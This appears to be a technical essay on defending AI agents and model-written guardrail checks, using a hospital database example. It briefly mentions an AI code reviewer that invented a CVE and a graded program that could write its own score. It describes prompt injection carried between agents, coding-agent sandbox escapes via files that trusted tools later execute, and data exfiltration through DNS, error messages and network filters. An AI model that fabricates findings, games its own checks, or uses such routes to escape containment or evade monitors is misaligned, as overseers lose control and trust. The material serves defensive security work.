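CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, agree on security but vary widely on usefulness. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give its original completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, which may explain part of the difference.

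A capability system's results also depend heavily on the operator's policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran 16 banking tasks three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL finished 32 of the 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that completed, while a few attacks succeeded without them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks with its policies turned off. It still lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on a typical task, CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent.

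Some of the failures occur because the privileged model must write code to process a tool's output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of each tool's output format. A hospital knows its own log format and needs only one short program, so a guardrail should have fewer of these failures than a general agent.

#### Where the tracking fails

Garby and colleagues found several leaks in CaMeL's tags. If a secret determines whether a variable changes, CaMeL tags the variable when it changes but not when it stays the same, even though both outcomes reveal something about the secret. CaMeL also treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer text. Its retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

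In another case, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever commands the file contained, so the file's author effectively chose the actions without changing the program. The same would happen if a guardrail's model wrote a check that took its rules from the log.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL interpreter and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Someone had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the second put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent's privileged model treated that request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

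A guardrail that reads another agent's log has the same weakness, even if CaMeL protects both. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own. No attacks succeeded when Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass instructions and outside data separately. This separation depends on the interpreter, which rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output.

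Garby and colleagues built a small language, LLMbda, to rule out leaks like those in CaMeL's tags. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted data can't influence trusted results in any LLMbda program, including one written by a model, except by affecting whether the program finishes or through an explicit exemption. An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the attacker replaced a bill in a file, and the same task told the agent to pay whatever bill the file contained.

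A guardrail always needs an exemption of this kind, because its verdict on a query has to depend on the query, which is untrusted. A rule against all untrusted influence would make the check impossible. The operator has to decide exactly which influence to allow. For the hospital, this is the list of databases that the query needs.

### Rules instead of programs

An operator can also have the model write checks in a restricted policy language instead of general-purpose code. Toyoda and colleagues name Cedar, Rego and CEL as policy languages that existing controls use. Cedar, which Amazon developed, is for writing rules about who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. These rules can't contain loops, open files or contact other machines, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

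The model could draft a rule once for a person to approve, or fill in a fixed template for each case. With a template, the model might supply only the names of the databases a query needs, and ordinary code would compare them with the hospital's table. The code has to treat those names as data, unlike Semantic Kernel, which ran a supplied value as Python.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examines 126 requirements for three kinds of agent and judges that fixed rules could enforce 93 of them, or 74%.

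| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |

Only five of the 93 needed more complex methods, such as tracking information or the order of actions. But the simple methods included fixed confirmation questions and prewritten replies, which a policy language can't provide without other code. Checking a tool call before it runs, which is what Cedar does best, was enough by itself for about 61 of the 126 requirements, judging from the published percentages. For medical records, it was enough for only 16 of the 57.

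The 74% also applies to agents whose requirements were already fairly precise. The researchers reviewed 80 agent benchmarks and found that 85% didn't state verifiable requirements. The medical-records benchmark had none either, so they had models write them. A real hospital's rules might be easier or harder to enforce.

Fixed rules couldn't handle requirements about an agent's tone, made-up facts or matters of judgment, such as whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. An operator can sometimes substitute a stricter rule, such as blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce but will frustrate customers who phrase the request differently.

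Without enforcement, agents broke an enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and test, even though the rules were in their prompts. Enforcing the rules didn't make the agents less useful. It raised GPT-5's completion rate from 59% to 72% on the in-car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical tasks. The researchers think clear error messages helped the agents find a permitted way to finish. But the researchers implemented the rules themselves, so the study doesn't show how well a model would write them.

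### The hospital check written three ways

In ordinary Python, the model writes the lists and the comparison into one program:

```python
needed = ["patient", "lab"]
allowed = ["patient"]
print("allow" if all(d in allowed for d in needed) else "deny")
```

In the second version, the guardrail supplies both lists and the model writes only a function:

```python
def check(needed, allowed):
    return "allow" if all(d in allowed for d in needed) else "deny"
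```

In ordinary Python, this function could still import a module and open a file. It can use only its two inputs if it runs in a language such as Monty, with a fixed clock and no host functions, or if a compiler like TACIT's has confirmed that it is pure.

The third version is a Cedar rule:

```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"query", resource)
when { principal.readable.containsAll(context.needed) };
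```

Here "principal" is the administrator, "readable" is the set of databases the hospital's table allows, and "needed" is the set the query uses.

| Version | What it could reach | What it could express | What a misled model could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python | Everything open to its process | Any computation | The verdict and anything within reach |
| Function of two lists | Two lists, processor time and memory | Any computation on the lists | The verdict |
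| Cedar rule | The facts that the guardrail supplies | Comparisons, set tests and combinations of conditions | The verdict, in every case the rule covers |

Cedar does less well in the last column than in the others. A bad rule that the model wrote and nobody reviewed could affect every later query until someone noticed. But Cedar is still the best choice for the hospital, because a person can read the rule once before using it.

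Cedar would suit other checks less well. One of EVOLVE's more useful checks parses an agent's Python code to look for risky modules, which a Cedar rule can't do. An operator could list the modules with ordinary code and use Cedar to decide which are acceptable. If the operator can't predict what the check will need to compute, a function in Monty is more practical.

The table also assumes that the operator grants nothing else. Pydantic warns that Monty "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe", because host functions run with the host's full rights. If the hospital gave its check a function that reads any file by name, the restricted language would offer little protection. An operator should therefore give the check already prepared data where possible, and otherwise a function limited to one narrow query. These grants are at least explicit, so a reviewer can read the whole list.

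### Rules that are safe to run but wrong

A function that always returns "allow" would run safely in any of these systems. So would a Cedar rule that permits every query.

VeriGuard's proofs can catch mistakes like these. For the hospital, its verifier might prove that for any two lists *N* and *A*, the function finishes and

label = "allow" ⟺ *N* ⊆ *A*.

This is much stronger than a few tests, because it covers every possible pair of lists. It would rule out the function that always returns "allow". But it doesn't cover the step that extracts the names of the databases. If that step finds no names, *N* is empty, and the function will return "allow" because the empty set is a subset of every set. The hospital should deny any query for which *N* is empty, and should extract the names with an ordinary query parser instead of a model.

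A person still has to compare the formula with the hospital's rule, though one line is easier to review than a program. The formula describes only the label, so proving it wouldn't rule out the function accessing files or the network. Monty or a compiler like TACIT's would still have to prevent that.

The hospital may not need a proof, because a computer can quickly test every possible pair of lists. With ten databases, each list has 2¹⁰ possible versions, ignoring order and repeats, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) pairs. But to know the right answer for each pair, the operator must already have a correct comparison function, and could use that instead of asking a model to write one.

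Testing is more useful when the operator can't write the whole rule but knows some facts about it. For example, requesting an additional database should never turn a denial into an approval, and gaining permission for a database should never turn an approval into a denial. A function that always returns "allow" satisfies both conditions, so the operator also needs examples that the check must deny. These tests can expose a bad check before the guardrail uses it, but a check that passes can still be wrong about anything they don't cover.

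## Can harm come out through the result of an isolated check?

Harm can come out through the result, because a sandbox limits what a check can access but the guardrail still has to read what the check returns. Suppose the hospital runs its check in gVisor inside a virtual machine, and neither layer has a flaw. The check can still return the wrong label, or text that misleads whoever reads it next. How much harm this does depends on what the check is allowed to return and what programs outside the sandbox do with it.

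### What the guardrail reads back

GuardAgent's checks return a label and a list of reasons. Other checks may also leave files, write log entries or send network traffic. These return paths differ greatly in how much they can carry. If the guardrail accepts only *m* different results, each result carries at most

log₂ *m* bits.

A result limited to "allow" or "deny" can carry one bit of information. A 500-character explanation written with the 95 printable ASCII characters can carry about 3,285 bits, which is enough for a password or an instruction to another model. Crashes and delays also carry a little information if an outsider can observe them.

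Even if each verdict leaks only one bit, the leaks can add up over many checks. If a hostile check could read a patient's record, anyone who saw whether a request went through could learn the answer to one yes-or-no question about the patient. The hospital's check receives only two lists of database names, so it has almost nothing to leak.

Explanations are riskier than true-or-false results because people and models read them. If EVOLVE's checks returned free text, it could contain a prompt injection aimed at the model that gives the final verdict. Text in a log can also mislead a later reader, and a misplaced line break may create a false entry.

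The error messages that GuardAgent uses for debugging are an easily overlooked return path, because a hostile check can raise an error containing any text. The guardrail could instead send the model only an error category, such as "syntax error" or "out of time", and a line number, but the model would then have less information for fixing accidental errors.

Rashidi describes a defence that applies a similar restriction to messages between agents. It converts each incoming message into a fixed, structured format, which removes manipulative text, and separately limits the detail in outgoing messages. In hundreds of simulated attacks, the defence substantially reduced the attackers' success rate without making the agents less useful. A verdict is much simpler than a conversation between agents, so a fixed format should suit it even better.

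### Files that trusted programs use later

Coding agents usually have permission to write files in the project they are working on. Programs outside the sandbox then read those files, and some of these programs treat them as instructions. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026), Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel described seven flaws of this and related kinds in four coding tools. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

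| Tool | What went wrong | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | A Git extension acted on project settings that the sandbox's path rules had missed | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a configuration file that the agent could write (CVE-2026-48124) | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had written into a configuration file | Google downgraded the report; no fix listed |
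| Antigravity | The sandbox permitted everything that its denylist left out | Google downgraded the report; no fix listed |
| Codex CLI | An allowlist approved a command by name without considering its arguments | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's control service, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed |

In the first four flaws, which follow the pattern most clearly, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program later ran code because of it. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* makes the same point in its headline. Stronger isolation around the agent's process wouldn't have helped, because the code ran somewhere else.

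Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem, but five of the seven flaws have been fixed, which suggests that the problem is real. Google considered the Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That is less reassuring for a guardrail, which has to process text from outsiders.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that sandboxes deny access by default and that helper programs run under the same restrictions as the agent. They also want tools to record which files an agent wrote, so that another program doesn't mistake them for the user's own. A guardrail can usually avoid this problem by not letting its checks write files. EVOLVE can't avoid it entirely, because it stores checks for reuse, and some of them have security weaknesses.

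Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework had a related flaw. Its agents could run Python in a sandbox, a remote session in Microsoft's cloud, and the framework had a function that copied files from the sandbox to the machine running the agent. According to Microsoft, the developers had accidentally made this function available to the model, which could choose where each file went.

The flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was an arbitrary file write that could let someone who influenced the agent's prompt place a file on the host and eventually run code there, even though the remote session's isolation worked. A similar weakness in the upload function could copy private files from the host into the session. Version 1.71.0 of the .NET edition removed the download function from the model's tools and restricted it to approved directories. Microsoft also added optional restrictions for uploads.

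An operator can apply the same fix to a guardrail. Ordinary code should control what leaves the sandbox and where it goes, and the check should never supply a file name or path.

### Data left for the next check

A check can also leave data for whatever runs after it. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its Containers service could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads, including other customers' workloads. Outside researchers found the flaw, and Cloudflare has fixed it.

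Starting a new container for every check is therefore not enough if the containers reuse the same storage. The operator also needs to know that the storage is blank. The simplest solution for the hospital is to give each check a read-only copy of the interpreter, a small amount of cleared memory and no writable disk.

### Network traffic

Network traffic can carry data out without passing through the guardrail. Vercel, a web hosting company, sells a sandbox that runs code in microVMs. In Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains that code inside a microVM doesn't need to escape if it can send whatever it has read to an outside server.

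Products differ in what they mean by turning off the network. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) describes how data could leave the sandbox of Amazon's AgentCore service through DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. A DNS lookup sends a name to outside servers, so code can hide data in the names it looks up. Hadad also found that the sandbox exposed credentials.

An empty allowlist can be ambiguous too, since it could mean that the code may contact nobody or that the operator hasn't set any limits. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, fixed in version 0.0.16, in which a policy with no allowed domains left the network open. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, an empty policy in Vercel's product blocks everything, including DNS. But an operator who sets no policy gets unrestricted internet access,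 and a policy that lists only network addresses leaves DNS open.

Allowing only a few trusted sites also has a weakness. Vercel's manual warns that its domain filter checks the name sent when a connection opens, but the connection may reach a different site on the same server.

In October 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this filter. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that code in the sandbox could misuse an approved server's digital certificate checks to make the server pass data to an attacker, without the sandbox contacting the attacker directly. Vercel had no patch by 13 October, and AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak "very hard" to patch. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't rule it out.

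This flaw needs an approved server, so it presumably doesn't affect a sandbox that isn't allowed to contact any server. The hospital's check can run in such a sandbox, but an agent that has to download software can't. For that case, Tuttle suggests that the operator allow downloads during set-up and cut off network access before any untrusted code runs.

Some checks need to call an outside service, and the operator then has to protect the credential used for the call. CodeRabbit removed nearly all credentials from its sandbox after its 2025 flaw. Vercel's firewall adds the credential outside the microVM, much as CodeRabbit's slides suggest. Cloudflare (2026) announced a similar system in April, with a separate, short-lived certificate authority for each sandbox so that the host can read and change encrypted requests.

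This prevents code from copying a credential, but the code can still use the service that the credential gives access to. The products that handle credentials can also be flawed. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let an add-on that a developer had approved once send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Version 0.55.0 fixed it.

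### A contained check can still be wrong

Isolating a check doesn't affect whether its verdict is true. Raina and Singh's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an AI code reviewer that invented a CVE and recommended dangerous fixes for it. The danger came from a developer believing the review, which a sandbox could not have prevented. Writing for Docker, which sells sandboxes, Raina and Singh argue that containing an agent doesn't remove the need to verify its output.

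Rashidi points out that every enforcement system in the survey assumes somebody wrote the policy correctly, and that none of the papers measures how often people get it wrong. A generated check adds another possible source of mistakes.

If the program being graded runs in the same process as the tests, it may be able to write its own score. It is safer to run the program in one sandbox, collect its answers, and compare them with the correct ones in another process that the program can't reach.

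A guardrail can also keep the final decision in a separate process, as Microsoft did when it kept the power to repair files away from its scanner. That process could combine the check with the operator's fixed rules:

verdict = "allow" ⟺ the fixed rules allow the action and the check returns "allow".

A hostile check can then refuse actions that it should permit, but it can't approve anything that the fixed rules forbid. For risks the rules don't cover, the outcome still depends on the check's answer.

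### When a check returns no verdict

A check may crash, run out of memory or never finish. The guardrail needs to limit the length of the check's output as well as its time and memory, because a check that prints endless text could exhaust the guardrail's own memory even if the sandbox works perfectly.

These limits turn every failure into a missing verdict, and the operator has to choose in advance what happens next. Failing closed means blocking the action, and failing open means allowing it. Let *q* be the probability that an action is forbidden, given that its check failed. Let *L* be the cost of letting a forbidden action through and *D* the cost of blocking a permitted one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

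*qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or equivalently *q* > *D* / (*L* + *D*).

If a leak of lab results is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the hospital should block whenever *q* is above 1%. The share of forbidden requests on an ordinary day is a poor estimate of *q*, because attackers can cause failures deliberately. If the hospital allows requests when the check fails, failures will be most common among the requests it most wants to stop.

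But blocking also has drawbacks. In the GuardAgent test without the toolbox and examples, failing closed would have stopped about 6% of the hospital requests, whether or not the rules permitted them. *D* can be very large, for example when a doctor needs a record in an emergency.

A hospital could reduce these harms by running a failed check once more in a fresh environment and then asking a person. This works only if failures are rare, because people who constantly get requests for approval may stop reading them. Rashidi cites a review of 290 reports of agents misusing files, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access and constantly approving its actions.

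Some actions can be undone, which lowers *L*. Rashidi describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into reversible steps, and in its developer's own tests it undid every step. Rashidi also describes a system that restores an earlier state in a few milliseconds. An operator might therefore fail open for edits to a draft document. But once an administrator has read a patient's results, nobody can undo that, so the hospital should fail closed and give doctors a separate emergency procedure that records each use.

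### The gap between checking an action and performing it

A correct verdict can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw: a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then acts on the outdated result.

In the hospital, the agent might revise an administrator's query after it passes the check but before sending it to the database. Or the administrator might move to another job while the request is waiting, and lose access to the patient database. In both cases, the result of the check would be correct when the check ran but out of date by the time the query reached the database.

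The gap between check and action is harder to close for web agents because an outsider controls the page. A study of ten open-source browser agents, described in Rashidi's July 2026 survey, found that pages can change between an agent's plan and its action, and that attackers can exploit this. An action can also run before the check is complete. In versions of Claude Code before 2.0.65, a hostile project could steal data, including Anthropic keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted it (CVE-2026-21852).

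The survey also covers *Mind the Gap*, which tested agents on 66 tasks designed around such flaws. Its defences rewrote prompts, monitored whether the checked information had changed, and merged tool calls. Together they reduced the share of runs with a flaw from 12% to 8%. The gain is modest, and an agent with a flaw in 8% of runs shouldn't be the only thing enforcing a hospital's rules.

Rashidi suggests checking the information again immediately before using it. For a database query, a guardrail can do better by keeping a copy of the exact text it checked and sending that copy to the database itself, without returning it to the agent. Just before sending, the guardrail confirms that the table of roles hasn't changed since the check, and runs the check again if it has.

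The approval should also work only once and expire within seconds. Rashidi finds that systems in much of the literature approve a permission, file or tool once and trust it from then on. One proposed system, PORTICO, withdraws an agent's permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. A guardrail could withdraw an "allow" in the same way.

### The hospital's check with one label

The hospital can combine most of these measures because its check needs so little. The guardrail starts a blank environment without a network connection, credentials or a writable disk, and copies in the two lists. It stops the check after two seconds and reads at most six bytes of output. A separate process then applies one line of ordinary code:

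```python
verdict = "allow" if finished and output == b"allow" else "deny"
```

The guardrail, not the check, sets "finished", and sets it to true only if the check ended normally within its limits. If the check crashes, times out, or returns a misspelled label or a page of persuasive text, the result is a denial.

| Return path | Label and free text | One label |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | May be wrong | May be wrong |
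| Explanation | Any text the check chooses | A fixed message from the guardrail |
| Log | May contain hostile text | Contains only values the guardrail wrote |
| Debugging | Error messages reach the model | The model learns only that the check failed |
| Data carried by the output | Thousands of bits | One bit |

The administrator loses something too, because a bare "deny" doesn't show which database caused the problem.

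The guardrail doesn't need to accept free text to report which databases a role may not read. It can number the hospital's ten databases and let the check return the numbers of the forbidden ones. There are 2¹⁰ possible combinations, so the list carries at most ten bits. The guardrail then looks up the names in its own table before showing them to anyone. The check should still have to return an explicit "allow" when the list is empty, because a check that crashes before finding anything may also return an empty list.
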